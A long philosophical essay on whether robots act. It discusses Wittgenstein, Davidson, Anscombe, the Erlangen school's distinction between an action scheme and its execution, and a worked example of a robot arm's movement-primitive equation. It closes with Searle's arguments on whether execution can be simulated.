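# Can Robots Act? Outward Procedure, Lived Execution and the Acting Subject

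## What it means to act, and what a first-person subject is supposed to add

Philosophers of action study what separates the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to it. A camera might record much the same movement when a man slips down the stairs as when a stuntman throws himself down them, but philosophers call only the stuntman's descent an action. Most of them tie actions to intentions or reasons. "Behaviour" is a broader term for any movement or output that an observer can describe. For most of its history, the field dealt with human beings and, at the margin, with animals. Robots are an awkward case because a robot arm can lift a cup or push a bishop across a chessboard with the same outward movements as a person, yet it is unclear whether anyone has done anything.

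Some philosophers hold that robots can act. Others reply that an action needs an acting subject, someone who carries it out and for whom it is "my" action, and that a robot is no such subject. Companies sell programs as "agents", but this doesn't settle the dispute, because software engineers and philosophers use the term differently. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, points out that engineers use "agentic" as a technical term for systems that pursue goals, use tools and run with some autonomy, whereas philosophers use "agency" to mean the capacity to act and argue about intention and mental causes.

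### Wittgenstein's arm

Most discussions start from a question in Ludwig Wittgenstein's late work *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein observed that whenever he raises his arm, his arm goes up, and asked what remains if we subtract the arm's going up from his raising it. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (2005), answering a reader's letter about this passage, noted that her arm would also rise if she fell into water that pushed it up, or if a strong person lifted it. She would not have raised it in either case, although raising an arm always involves its going up.

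The question seems to treat action as movement plus something else. *Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Descartes, Hobbes and Hume looked for this extra element among desires and acts of will. Their modern successors look to intentions. Wittgenstein considered several candidates in the surrounding remarks and found problems with them. One was the feeling in muscles and joints, but he imagined a man in a laboratory, eyes shut and under an electric current, who has that feeling and says he is moving his arm up and down while it lies still. Another was a wish, but a person who raises her arm does not wish for it to rise and then wait for the result. Someone who has decided to ring a bell at five does not report at five, as if surprised, that her arm is going up. Wittgenstein suggested that this absence of surprise marks voluntary movement.

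Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein wanted the question answered. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) assigns it to an imagined interlocutor and argues that it rests on a category mistake which Wittgenstein rejects. Several later philosophers also deny that an action consists of a movement plus an extra ingredient. This matters for robots because, if actions did have these two parts, engineers who copied the movement would have produced one of them, and we could ask whether they had also supplied the other. Otherwise, even a perfect copy of the movement may not be part of an action.

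### Two answers

Suppose a woman comes home after dark. She raises her arm to the switch by the door and flips it. The light comes on and brightens the room. A prowler outside sees the window light up and learns that she is home.

The scene is adapted from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose 1963 paper opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), the collection in which he set out the causal theory of action. According to Davidson, someone who does something for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. "Pro attitude" is a deliberately broad term that covers desires, moral views, social conventions and passing whims. The woman wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do so. Davidson called such a pair of attitudes the primary reason, and his main thesis was that the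 primary reason causes the action. His argument was about what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. The woman might also have wanted to test a new bulb, and known that flipping the switch would do that too, but flipped it only so that she could see. She would then have had two reasons and acted on one, and Davidson could find no other way to explain the difference than that one of them moved her to act.

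In his view, her flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the prowler are one action described in three ways. The action is intentional under the first two descriptions and unintentional under the third.

Davidson himself showed that a movement caused by a belief and a want need not be an action. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of them. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and want have caused the movement that would satisfy the want, but he has not let go intentionally or acted at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another of Davidson's cases, a would-be killer shoots and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim. The man does act, but the theory gives the wrong answer about whether he killed his victim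 intentionally. The cause must therefore produce the movement "in the right way", and philosophers have proposed many accounts of what that way is. Alfred Mele required the intention to be the proximate cause of the deed. Harry Frankfurt required the causal mechanism to keep guiding the movement while it lasts. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances, which the climber's was not, since his fingers would have opened in the same way had the rope been stickier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records no agreed solution, and Davidson later contradicted an early footnote in which he had looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions.

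These repairs appeal to guidance and sensitivity, which a feedback controller can give a robot arm, as when the arm tightens its grip because a cup starts to slip. A robot may therefore meet the "in the right way" condition more easily than the climber does. It is harder to say whether the robot has anything that deserves to be called a belief or a pro attitude.

The causal theory can be stated without the first person. Later causalists went further than Davidson and turned it into a definition, roughly: an event *e* is an intentional action of *x* under a description *d* if and only if *x* has a pro attitude towards events with a property *F*, *x* believes that *e*, under *d*, has *F*, and these two states cause *e* in the right way. An observer could tell from what the woman at the switch says and does whether each condition holds in her case. Davidson denied that strict laws connect mental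 descriptions with physical ones, so an observer could not deduce her reasons from the state of her brain alone, but would still be identifying them from a third-person position.

G. E. M. Anscombe, who translated the *Investigations* into English, went about it differently. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Why is the woman raising her arm? "I'm turning on the light." Why? "To see where I'm going." Each answer gives a wider description under which she is acting intentionally, and together they form an order of means and ends. If someone asks her why she is warning the prowler, she will reply that she did not know she was doing that, and the question then has no application. ("For no particular reason" is a different sort of reply, because it accepts the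 question.)

The woman can give these answers without watching herself, whereas a friend in the doorway has to look to find out what she is doing. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in his record, and if the shopper's list doesn't match it, the mistake is in what the shopper did. Similarly, if the woman presses the doorbell by mistake in the dark, the mistake is in what she did. Her knowledge is the standard for judging what happens, which is one thing Anscombe meant when she borrowed from Thomas Aquinas the phrase that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands".

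Anscombe argued that to call an action intentional is not to mention any extra feature it has at the time, such as something inner that accompanies the movement. John McDowell, whom Ozaltun quotes in an article on practical knowledge, insists that an agent has such knowledge only if what she says is happening really is happening. The woman therefore knows about the light in the room as well as her own plans.

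An observer can write "she knows without observation that she is turning on the light", but he is reporting knowledge that she expresses by saying "I", and he cannot replace that "I" with a name and leave the rest unchanged. A thought experiment in Anscombe's later paper "The First Person" shows why, and Wiseman, in *What am I and What am I doing?*, connects it with *Intention*. Imagine a society in which everyone has their own letter, from "B" to "Z", on the chest and back, where they cannot see it, and the same letter "A" on the inside of the wrist. People use the chest letters to report what others do. To report their own actions, they look and say "A did such-and-such". These reports can all be true, and when B says "A did such-and-such", the statement is true just when B did it. Yet each person knows his own actions by observing them, as the detective knows the shopper's. On Wiseman's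 reading, "A" belongs to a practice of observing, whereas "I" belongs to the practice of asking and answering "Why?". An observer can therefore state Anscombe's account in the third person, but he cannot leave the first person out of it.

Many philosophers dispute her claim that acting intentionally requires this knowledge. The reply "I didn't know I was doing that" gives the claim only limited support, because it usually expresses complete unawareness. It shows at most that agents must have some awareness of their intentional actions, which falls short of knowledge. A better argument starts from assertion. Anyone who is doing something intentionally can correctly say that she is doing it, one can correctly say only what one knows, and so she knows. The first step is doubtful. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on the late sections of *Intention*, concludes that doing something intentionally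 does not strictly require knowing that one is doing it. In *How We Know What We're Doing*, Paul accepts that agents know without observation what they are doing, but argues that they infer it from their intentions. If Paul is right, practical knowledge is ordinary inference from an unusual starting point, and a machine with access to its own plans might seem much better placed to have it.

Davidson is also closer to Anscombe than the textbooks suggest. On the standard reading, he holds that only a movement's causal history makes it an action. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, finds a further requirement in the early essays. The agent has a general belief, such as that turning on lights makes rooms bright, which helps to cause the action. She must also have a belief about the particular action she is performing. This second belief causes nothing; it is her awareness of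 what she is doing. The climber in Davidson's own counterexample lacks this awareness, so Davidson could have answered the counterexample by pointing this out, and Hunter admits that he cannot fully explain why Davidson never did. Even if Hunter is right about Davidson, others can still hold the purely causal theory.

### Four meanings of "first-person subject"

Anscombe explains the first person's role in action through knowledge. Other philosophers explain it in other ways, and the phrase "first-person acting subject" now covers at least four things, which a healthy adult usually has together.

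Someone has I-thoughts if she can think about herself as herself, in a way that no name or description can replace. For example, a woman might read a note complaining that the tenant of number four leaves her lights on all night, and agree that the tenant is a nuisance, before realizing that she is the tenant. In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Baker treats this capacity as necessary for forming intentions.

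Felt execution is the experience of doing something while doing it, which psychologists study as the "sense of agency". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises Patrick Haggard's work on what he calls intentional binding, in which people experience a voluntary action and its effect as more tightly connected when they understand the effect as the consequence of their own action. According to this summary, the sense of agency weakens when actions fail to produce their intended effects or when unintended effects occur. The man in Wittgenstein's laboratory shows how mistaken this feeling can be.

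The performer's standpoint is the position of someone carrying out an action rather than watching it. Philosophers who draw on Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, hold that philosophy of action should be done from this standpoint. Wittgenstein was more cautious, and gave the example of a man who announces that he will now take two powders and that in half an hour he will be sick. Both are predictions, and the man does not base the first on observing himself. But Wittgenstein remarked that calling him the agent in the first case and merely the observer in the second explains nothing. Anyone who argues from the performer's standpoint must therefore explain what occupying it consists in, and the obvious candidates are I-thoughts, felt execution and practical knowledge.

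Finally, practical knowledge, as Anscombe described it, does not reduce to the other three. In one of her examples, a man directs a building project without seeing it. He knows what is going on at the site because he is having it done, though he feels none of it in his muscles. I-thoughts are often mere forecasts, such as "I am going to be sick". The woman at the switch alerts the prowler, if anyone does, but she has no practical knowledge of her act under that description. Someone who says that a robot "lacks a first-person perspective" is therefore making one or more of four claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

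### The positions

Philosophers and engineers have given four main answers to the question whether robots act:

- Robots act.
- Robots act, but in a lesser degree than people do.
- What robots do is action without an acting subject.
- What robots do is not action, because execution belongs to a subject and nothing can simulate it.

The claim that robots act usually relies on the causal theory of action. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, takes from Davidson a definition of agency as the capacity for actions that are intentional, rational and explicable by the mental states that cause them, and then looks for these features in an artificial agent's world model. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes another version, in which some authors credit AI with acting for reasons but drop the model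 of beliefs and desires because it fits machines so badly. If nothing inside the machine were a belief or a pro attitude except in name, that would count against the Davidsonian version. If intentional action required practical knowledge and robots had none, that would count against both versions, because a robot could meet all their conditions and still not act intentionally.

Those who think action comes in degrees start from a mismatch between theory and ordinary speech. In *Technik und Handeln*, the sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer contrast classical theories in their discipline, on which only human beings can act, with the looser way people speak of software agents and mobile robots that will soon plan and act for them. A graded concept of action fills this gap with levels, from causing a change up to acting for reasons. Leonard Dung's "agency profile" similarly scores a system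 on several dimensions instead of one. Ordinary language already has a similar range, since we say that fire burns a log, ants build a nest, a cat stalks a bird and a woman knits a sweater. But if a robot's lesser action is only activity in the sense in which fire is active, the graded view extends the word "action" to robots without showing that they do anything more than fire does. The view would fail more directly if some necessary condition of action did not come in degrees, and the capacity for I-thoughts seems to many to be such a condition.

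The idea of action without an acting subject has philosophical precedents. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur complained that analyses like Davidson's leave the agent out, and Buddhist and Japanese philosophers have discussed action that needs no self, though they had human beings in mind. One reason to accept the idea is that people can describe, teach and recognise lifting a cup without regard to who is lifting it. A proof that the description already includes the doer would count against it. Anscombe thought that descriptions such as "building a house" or "writing on the blackboard" use the concept of human action, which she defined by the question "Why?" If "lifting a cup" does so too, it is not true of a movement to which that question does not apply, and removing the subject leaves behaviour rather than action.

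The claim that robots do not act at all depends on a distinction between an action scheme, which is a repeatable type such as lifting a cup, and its execution (in German, *Vollzug*), which is the carrying out of that scheme on one occasion by the one who acts. On this view, a robot reproduces the scheme, but there is no execution. The claim would be undermined if people clearly act in some cases without the supposed first-person element, because its absence from a robot would then not show that the robot fails to act. It would also be undermined if, for some actions, a good enough simulation were the real thing. Either way, if only the performer can tell that an execution has taken place, defenders of the claim need to explain how they know of anyone's executions but their own.

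None of the four theses is about blame. A cat that stalks a bird acts, but nobody holds it morally responsible, because responsibility requires at least some grasp of right and wrong. People can also be responsible for failing to act, for example by not giving a warning. Someone could therefore think that a delivery robot acts and still expect its owner to pay for a window it breaks.

Consciousness is also a separate matter, though how separate depends on which of the four meanings is used. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) observes that an embodied agent that acquired its abilities by dealing with the world would so far be an instance of artificial intelligence only. For artificial consciousness, the world would also have to appear to it in some way from a first-person perspective. The causal theory, as its defenders usually state it, does not require that anything appear to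 the agent, so an unconscious robot could satisfy it. Anyone who makes felt execution a condition of action also makes consciousness one, but those who require I-thoughts or practical knowledge need a further argument to show that action requires consciousness.

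## A robot arm that lifts a cup: the scheme of an action and its execution

A robot arm at a kitchen counter closes its gripper around a cup and raises it 30 centimetres to a shelf. A person putting the cup away would move it along much the same path. Philosophers of the German Erlangen school nevertheless hold that the arm does not act, because it lacks the performer's standpoint. Their argument is easier to judge once we know how much of the action a machine reproduces.

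### What the arm reproduces

Roboticists have no settled definition of action. In *Action representations in robotics*, Zech, Renaudo and colleagues (2018) found 1,575 papers on action and representation and classified 152 major contributions to robotics among them. They complained that the field still lacked a clear understanding of the concept and established criteria for applying it.

Engineers nonetheless have good ways of storing a movement so that a robot can produce it again when conditions change. One is the dynamic movement primitive, which Auke Ijspeert, Jun Nakanishi and Stefan Schaal developed in the early 2000s. It is an older method, and many current robots instead run learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into motor commands. But in a movement primitive a reader can see what every part does. For the height of the gripper, the equation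 is

τ²ÿ = α(β(g − y) − τẏ) + f

Here y is the height of the gripper above its starting point, ẏ is its velocity and ÿ its acceleration. The goal, g, is the height at which the movement should end. The time constant τ scales the duration of the movement, so doubling it makes the same lift take twice as long. The constants α and β set how strongly the distance to the goal accelerates the gripper and how strongly its speed slows it down. An engineer can use the last term, f, to shape the movement, for example by giving the lift a gentle start or a brief pause halfway up. This term fades to zero towards the end so that the gripper still arrives at g. An arm that moves in three dimensions needs three such equations.

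Take the simplest case, in which f = 0, α = 25, β = α/4 = 6.25 and τ = 1 second. The gripper starts at rest at height 0 and the goal is 0.30 metres. The equation then reduces to ÿ = 156.25(0.30 − y) − 25ẏ. Because β is a quarter of α, the gripper arrives as quickly as that pull allows without overshooting, and its height after t seconds is

y = 0.30 × [1 − (1 + 12.5t)e^(−12.5t)]

After 0.2 seconds, 12.5t is 2.5, and the square bracket comes to 1 − 3.5 × 0.082, or about 0.71. The gripper has covered about 0.21 of its 0.30 metres. After half a second it is within half a centimetre of the goal. (It also sets off at nearly five times the acceleration of gravity, so an engineer with a full cup would choose a larger τ or use f to soften the start.)

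Suppose someone raises the shelf by 10 centimetres at 0.2 seconds, and a camera updates g to 0.40. The gripper has already begun to brake, but it speeds up again without anyone having to program a second movement. It reaches about 0.385 metres at 0.5 seconds and comes to rest at the new height.

By changing g and τ, an engineer can produce fast or slow lifts to any height within reach, all recognisably of the same kind. In this respect the equation models an action scheme rather well. But with f = 0 it also describes a weight on a spring with a damper, and the same kind of equation describes a door swinging shut on a hydraulic closer, though nobody thinks the door acts. Zech and colleagues left plain controllers out of their survey because a controller that merely drives a value to a set point lacks most of what they look for in a representation of action. A learned f adds a characteristic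 shape. Richer representations add a prediction of what the movement will cause, which the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod considered essential.

None of the symbols stands for anyone who acts. Engineers call g the "goal", but in the equation it is a number that a person or another program has entered. Decker and Gutmann (2012), in *Robo- and Informationethics*, ask whether terms such as "autonomous systems" properly characterise the devices or are mere metaphors, and one can ask the same about "goal". The lack of a term for someone who acts shows only that the equation is an observer's description, which would leave out the one who acts even if there were one. We cannot conclude from it that nobody lifts the cup, because the equations with which physiologists model a human reach have no term for the person either, and people do reach for cups.

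### Scheme and execution

The distinction between a scheme and its execution comes from the Erlangen school, which the philosophers Wilhelm Kamlah and Paul Lorenzen founded in the 1960s. They wanted to rebuild the language of logic and science step by step from everyday activities that people can show one another. Kuno Lorenz and Peter Janich continued this work, Janich under the name "culturalism".

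On Kamlah and Lorenzen's account, talking about an action scheme means knowing when someone does the same thing again. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Forschung* (Gethmann, Buxmann et al. 2022), a German study of AI in scientific research, adopts this account. Citing Lorenz, it compares the scheme to a strategy, and the scheme's execution at a particular time and place to a single game. A strategy can be a winning one even if nobody ever plays it.

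The comparison does not distinguish occurrences from executions, and the dispute about the robot arm depends on that distinction. An occurrence is an event that a bystander can count, such as each of three lifts at the counter this morning. An execution also requires someone who does the lifting. When people lift cups, the number of occurrences equals the number of executions, so the distinction rarely matters. When the arm lifts a cup three times, the bystander still counts three occurrences, but whether there were any executions is disputed. The distinction between a repeatable type and its single cases cannot settle this, because it also applies to sunsets, which nobody carries out. The school therefore has to explain what execution adds.

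Dirk Hartmann, a culturalist like Janich, proposed criteria for telling actions from mere behaviour, and Grunwald (2009), in *Zum Handlungsbegriff in Technikphilosophie und Technikethik*, applies them to technology. One can attribute an action to an actor, the actor can carry it out or leave it undone, and it can succeed or fail. Someone can succeed or fail in crossing an icy road, but not in slipping on it. Two coughing fits may look and sound alike although one is a mishap and the other is a warning to a business partner who is about to make a mistake in a negotiation, so an observer must interpret the situation to tell them apart.

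People learn schemes from other people. A father teaching his daughter to lift a cup raises one from the table and then lets her try. When she drags it, he shakes his head and shows her again. He lifts a jug to show that the object may vary, and slides the cup sideways to show what does not count as lifting. Eventually she lifts the cup properly, and soon she also protests when he slides it and pretends to have lifted it.

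In *Dialogischer Konstruktivismus*, Lorenz (2008) distinguishes two roles in which people acquire and pass on experience. In the I-role one acts and speaks, and in the you-role one experiences and understands. The father begins in the I-role, lifting the cup, while the daughter in the you-role has to recognise what he is doing. Then they change places. Lorenz holds that individuality and sociality depend on each other, and that people develop both gradually, only by learning from one another. If he is right, the daughter becomes an acting subject as she learns with her father what counts as the same action, and this subject did not exist as a private observer before the lessons began.

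The lesson with the cup also suggests why the two roles presuppose each other. If the daughter could raise her arm with the cup but could not tell lifting from dragging, she could not notice a mistake or try to do the same thing again. Her movement would count as a lift only to her father. If she could only watch, she would see the cup go up without understanding that lifting is something to do, and that it might be her turn to do it. The second half of the argument is weaker, since spectators can recognise a triple somersault that they could never perform. A defender can answer that they would not recognise it as a feat if they had never jumped, turned or fallen themselves. On this view, people must have performed some actions to recognise any, but they need not be able to perform each one they recognise.

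### The case against the arm

According to the argument, an event is an action only if someone executes it, and one executes an action from the performer's standpoint. Even a complete description of lifting a cup gives only the observer's standpoint. Engineers built the robot arm to satisfy such a description, so on this view the arm instantiates the scheme without executing it.

The doubtful step is inferring what the arm lacks from how engineers built it. A machine can have features that are missing from its builders' description. For example, the arm casts a shadow, which does not appear in the equation.

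Carl Friedrich Gethmann, who wrote the chapter on action in the study of AI in research, offers an argument that might close the gap. He contrasts theories that treat actions as the effects of causes, such as Davidson's, with theories that treat them as attempts to realise purposes. He favours the second kind, which separates the agent's experience of her own action (the *Vollzugsperspektive*, or performance perspective) from an outsider's description of it (the *Berichtsperspektive*, or report perspective). Someone who says "I promise to visit you tomorrow" has normally made a promise and put herself under an obligation, whereas someone who says "Somebody promises to visit you tomorrow" has at best reported a promise, and the report is good if it is reliable. Replacing the "I" with a description of the speaker therefore loses something. Gethmann concludes that devices do not author actions,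 and that we cannot credit them with the events they cause as things they have done.

Whether or not machines can promise, the example of promising does not apply well to lifting a cup. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances is promising, but saying "I am lifting the cup" does not lift it. "I am lifting the cup" and "Somebody is lifting the cup" can describe the same lift. The first sentence may express practical knowledge, but the lift happens whether or not anyone reports it. The example of promising therefore shows that some actions need a first-person speaker, but not that every action does.

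In the cup example, Gethmann therefore has to rely on the agent's experience of being the author of her actions. He also holds that the natural sciences describe human beings only in the report perspective and are not competent to judge the performance perspective. But if inspection from outside cannot reveal an author in a human being, it cannot establish that the arm has none. Gethmann's case against the arm does not depend on inspection, because he says that a device is a priori incapable of being an author and only ever applies what human intelligence has laid down. This avoids the difficulty, but it makes the exclusion of robots look like part of the definition of "author".

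Gethmann also cannot deny that the arm acts just because the equation accounts for everything it does. Critics object that if people began their actions without being caused to, they would break the causal order that physics assumes. Gethmann replies that "every event has a cause" is a methodological assumption of the natural sciences, not one of their discoveries, and that an action can bring something new into the world and still have causes in another respect. But if a woman's lift can have causes and still be hers, the fact that the arm's movements have causes is not enough to disqualify it.

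Gethmann supports his conclusion with the way people treat machines. We scold a person who gives us wrong directions, or explain the mistake to him, but we return, repair or replace a navigation device that makes the same error. This is true, but the difference concerns blame, and a cat that stalks a bird seems to act even though it can't be blamed. Gethmann has to reject that example because he says that animals, like devices, are not authors of actions. Anyone who thinks that the cat plainly acts has a reason to doubt the principle that excludes the robot.

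There is also a tension within the chapter. Gethmann rejects the view that knowledge is a private inner process that a person sometimes expresses, and he insists that anybody must be able to follow a procedure for establishing truth. By the same standard, others should be able to observe execution. Brain imaging might make this possible. Zech and colleagues summarise studies in which the motor cortex was active only when people really moved, while the supplementary motor area was also active when they imagined moving. An observer can therefore tell a lift from an imagined lift, but he can do the same with the robot by checking whether the program ran in simulation or sent current to the motors.

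A likelier place to look is how people respond to each other's actions. They ask for reasons, raise doubts, and expect anyone who asserts something to defend it. Gethmann says that machines can support such exchanges but cannot take part in them. An arm that runs a movement primitive certainly does not. This leaves the question of why one must be able to argue in order to lift a cup.

In a 1999 essay, Janich approached robots through communication, considering whether machines could substitute for communicative competence. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, adopt his claim that in principle they cannot. People communicate within intentional actions that they see from several perspectives, and they rely on gestures and on much that they never put into words. A technical system, by contrast, transmits disembodied information. Funk and Coeckelbergh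 conclude that we should understand robots as tools within human practices, although far more complicated ones than hammers, and not as autonomous, intelligent or creative actors.

They nonetheless distinguish tools by their autonomy, according to where the energy, movement and control come from. With a hand axe, all three come from the user's body. A weaving machine or an excavator supplies energy and some routine movement. A tool with "embedded technical autonomy" copes with unforeseen situations, for example by replying spontaneously to a sentence its makers had not expected, but people set its ends. A "semi-autonomous" tool also sets some of its own aims. Their example is a social robot that registers that its user keeps forgetting his door key and starts playing memory games with him. They regard the last form, total autonomy, as hypothetical.

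Janich's premise is about communication, and lifting a cup requires none. To apply the premise to the cup, Funk and Coeckelbergh would need something like Lorenz's claim that people learn all their actions, including the silent ones, from one another. They argue that the robot with the memory games is still a tool because people monitor it and step in when it malfunctions. But a driving instructor with a second brake pedal also monitors and steps in, and the learner is still the one driving. Funk and Coeckelbergh also concede that a totally autonomous device is not inconceivable and that "tool" might then be the wrong word for it. This concession is hard to reconcile with Janich's claim that machines cannot replace human communicative competence even in principle. Without the words "in principle", their conclusion applies only to the robots we have now.

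### A robot that learns by being shown

Engineers seldom choose the shape term f by hand. In learning from demonstration, a person takes the arm by the wrist and leads it through the lift while sensors record its height many times a second. Software works out the velocity and acceleration and puts them into the equation, which engineers have rearranged so that f stands alone:

f = τ²ÿ − α(β(g − y) − τẏ)

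The result is the extra push needed at each moment to make the plain spring move as the teacher moved the arm. If she lifts slowly and the gripper passes 0.10 metres at a steady 0.2 metres per second, then with the same constants and goal as before, f is −25 × (6.25 × 0.20 − 0.2), or about −26. The minus sign means that she was holding back a movement that would otherwise have sped up. The software then approximates the series of these values with overlapping bell-shaped curves and stores the curves' heights. The arm can use those few numbers to repeat her lift, including her hesitation near the top, and to adapt it to a shelf of a different height.

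The arm appears to fill both of Lorenz's roles. It records the teacher's movement while being guided, and afterwards it performs the same movement itself. Similar movements yield similar stored numbers, so a program can also compare a new movement with the stored ones and classify it as a lift or a push.

A defender of the Erlangen view will reply that fitting a curve is not understanding what someone does. If the teacher's elbow bumps the kettle halfway up, the curve includes the jolt, because nothing in it separates what she did from what happened to her. The daughter at the table would leave the jolt out. But if the teacher gives ten demonstrations and bumps the kettle in only one, the jolt nearly disappears in the average. Psychologists have also found that young children often copy the pointless steps of a demonstration as faithfully as the useful ones, so slavish copying does not prove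 that a learner has failed to recognise an action.

Correction is a better place to look for a difference. While the software fits the curve, any mismatch with the demonstration is an error in what it has stored, like the detective's mistake. When the arm replays the lift, a mismatch is an error in the movement, like the shopper's, and the controller corrects the movement. In both cases the standard is whatever the teacher did. The daughter could see her father slide the cup and tell him that he hadn't lifted it. An arm that only fits curves has no basis for finding fault with a demonstration, so if the teacher slides the cup ten times, the arm will slide it too.

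Engineers can supply such a basis, for example by adding a sensor that checks whether the cup has ended up on the shelf and letting the program discard demonstrations that fail the check. The program's standard would then come from the engineers, but the daughter also got hers from someone else, her father.

If the two roles consist in producing movements and sorting them, a robot that learns from demonstration can fill both. To exclude the robot, a defender has to require more, perhaps that the learner can question the standard and hold other people to it, or that it matters to the learner whether the lift succeeds. Such a requirement is reasonable for an adult member of a community, but toddlers lift cups long before they can argue about what counts as lifting, and few people would deny that they are already doing something.

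### Whether the definition presupposes a human performer

Each time a machine meets one of the conditions, the defender seems to add another that only people meet. Critics can fairly suspect that the definition included a human performer from the start, and Gethmann gives them some grounds. He counts an intelligent achievement as human exactly when it is appropriate to assign it to a being that is the author of its actions, and he judges what is appropriate largely by how we already treat people and machines. If that is the test, the conclusion that robots do not act reflects our present habits and would change if those habits changed.

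The Erlangen philosophers can answer that they begin with everyday practice rather than looking for a boundary by inspecting candidates. They begin there because technical terms, including the roboticist's "goal" and "action", get their meaning from everyday practice. People built cup-lifting robots only because they already knew how to lift cups and wanted somebody or something else to do it. Because these robots copy a human action, explaining human action in terms of them would be backwards.

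This is a good argument about the order in which we come to understand things, but it does not show how far the concept of action extends. People learned the word "pump" from devices made for a purpose, before anyone knew that the heart is a pump, and they were right to apply the word to an organ that nobody had made. In the same way, we could learn what action is from people and then discover that some machines act.

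Hartmann's criteria allow a fairer test, because they mention an actor without requiring that the actor be human. The gripper can miss the cup, but this does not clearly meet the criterion of success and failure. Suppose the engineer types 0.50 instead of 0.30 for the goal g. The gripper goes to 0.50 metres, as the equation requires, and smashes the cup against the cupboard above. The arm has reached g, so it has failed only relative to what the engineer wanted. As for leaving an action undone, an arm that someone has switched off does not refrain from lifting. An arm that halts because its camera has detected a child's hand comes closer, although the danger to the child may be a reason only for the people who wrote the rule. Attribution is harder still. Grunwald says that when a lorry stops, the driver acts by pressing the brake. An arm that finds its own way to the cup has no driver, and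 it is not obvious that its engineers, who may be asleep at the time, are lifting the cup.

Grunwald's verdict on robots is milder than Gethmann's. At first sight, he sees no reason to deny that a robot plans if it compares its situation with a target state, assembles possible courses of action from its stored knowledge and selects one. But he calls this a very reduced kind of planning, for two reasons. First, the robot adapts by trial and error, whereas people who planned houses or the Apollo flights to the moon first settled what they wanted and thought the whole project through. Second, the robot cannot revise the decisions that people made before it began to plan, such as the range of solutions it may consider and the control architecture that keeps it within set limits.

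Reliance on trial and error no longer separates robots from people, if it ever did, because motion-planning programs routinely compute a path around obstacles before the arm moves. The arm at the counter does lack the ability to revise prior decisions, because its equation turns a goal into a movement and cannot set the goal aside or replace it. But this kind of limit comes in degrees. The robot that starts memory games has some latitude in what it aims at, and people cannot revise everything about what they want. Grunwald himself wrote that robots could not "so far" change the conditions under which they operate. If this limit is why the arm does not act, or acts only in a reduced sense, we can establish that by examining the machine and the people who set its goals, without first settling whether anyone occupies its standpoint.

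## A calculation, a chess move and a promise: whether execution can be simulated

The robot arm in the kitchen reproduces the scheme of lifting a cup, but the Erlangen philosophers deny that it executes the scheme. A bolder claim is that no machine could even simulate an execution. A simulation copies only what an observer can record about a process, which on the Erlangen view leaves the execution out. On this view, an execution either takes place or it doesn't, and a simulated one is not an execution. An actor who "pretends" to cross the stage by walking across it has crossed it, whereas a film of him doing so only shows the crossing.

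If this is right, it should hold for every action. But calculating, playing chess and making a promise differ a good deal in how much depends on who does them.

### Storms and sums

This debate usually opens with a comparison from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he observed that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a rainstorm will get us wet, or that a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything.

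He supported this with a thought experiment in which he is alone in a room, ignorant of Chinese, with English instructions for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the instructions so well that the characters he passes back read like a native speaker's answers. He does everything a computer following the same instructions would do, yet he has no idea what the questions are about.

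The usual reply is that simulating some things amounts to doing them. If one computer simulates another computer adding 7 and 5, it really does produce the sum, 12. In *Robot sociality*, the cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard (2017) notes that to simulate the running of a program is to run it, and asks whether a sufficiently good simulation of social life might likewise be social life.

Both examples are correct, so neither can be a model for every case. Rain is wet because it consists of water, and a weather program contains only numbers that stand for water. But an addition needs only the right relations between numbers, and the simulation preserves those. In general, a simulated X is a real X if the simulation preserves whatever makes something an X. So before we can say whether a machine could only simulate an act, we have to know what makes it that act. This may be the outward result,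 the formal structure of what happens, or the one who does it. A forged signature, for example, can look exactly like the real one and still not be a signature, because the wrong person wrote it.

### Adding 7 and 5

A calculator adds 7 and 5 in binary, as 0111 and 0101, starting from the right. One and one make two, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The next two columns also produce carries, and the result is 1100, which is 12. A schoolgirl with a pencil or a suitable arrangement of water valves can go through the same steps and get an equally correct answer.

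The right answer alone does not make this calculating, since a boy who copies "12" from the schoolgirl's page also has the right answer without following the procedure. The calculator does follow the procedure, which doesn't seem to require I-thoughts, felt execution or any other first-person element. Searle himself wrote that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality" (the feature by which beliefs and desires are about something). If the machine does calculate, then calculating needs no first-person subject.

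Searle wrote that a computer that prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" has no idea that the figure means four or that it means anything. Strictly speaking, he argued, it doesn't even manipulate symbols, because nothing in it symbolises anything. He went further in a later book, arguing, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, that computers run programs and answer questions only because people, who have minds, can interpret them as doing so.

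A single component shows what he had in mind, because its physical properties don't determine whether it computes "and" or "or". Suppose its output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If we read a high voltage as 1, the component computes "and", since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The same component computes "or" if we read a high voltage as 0, since the output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

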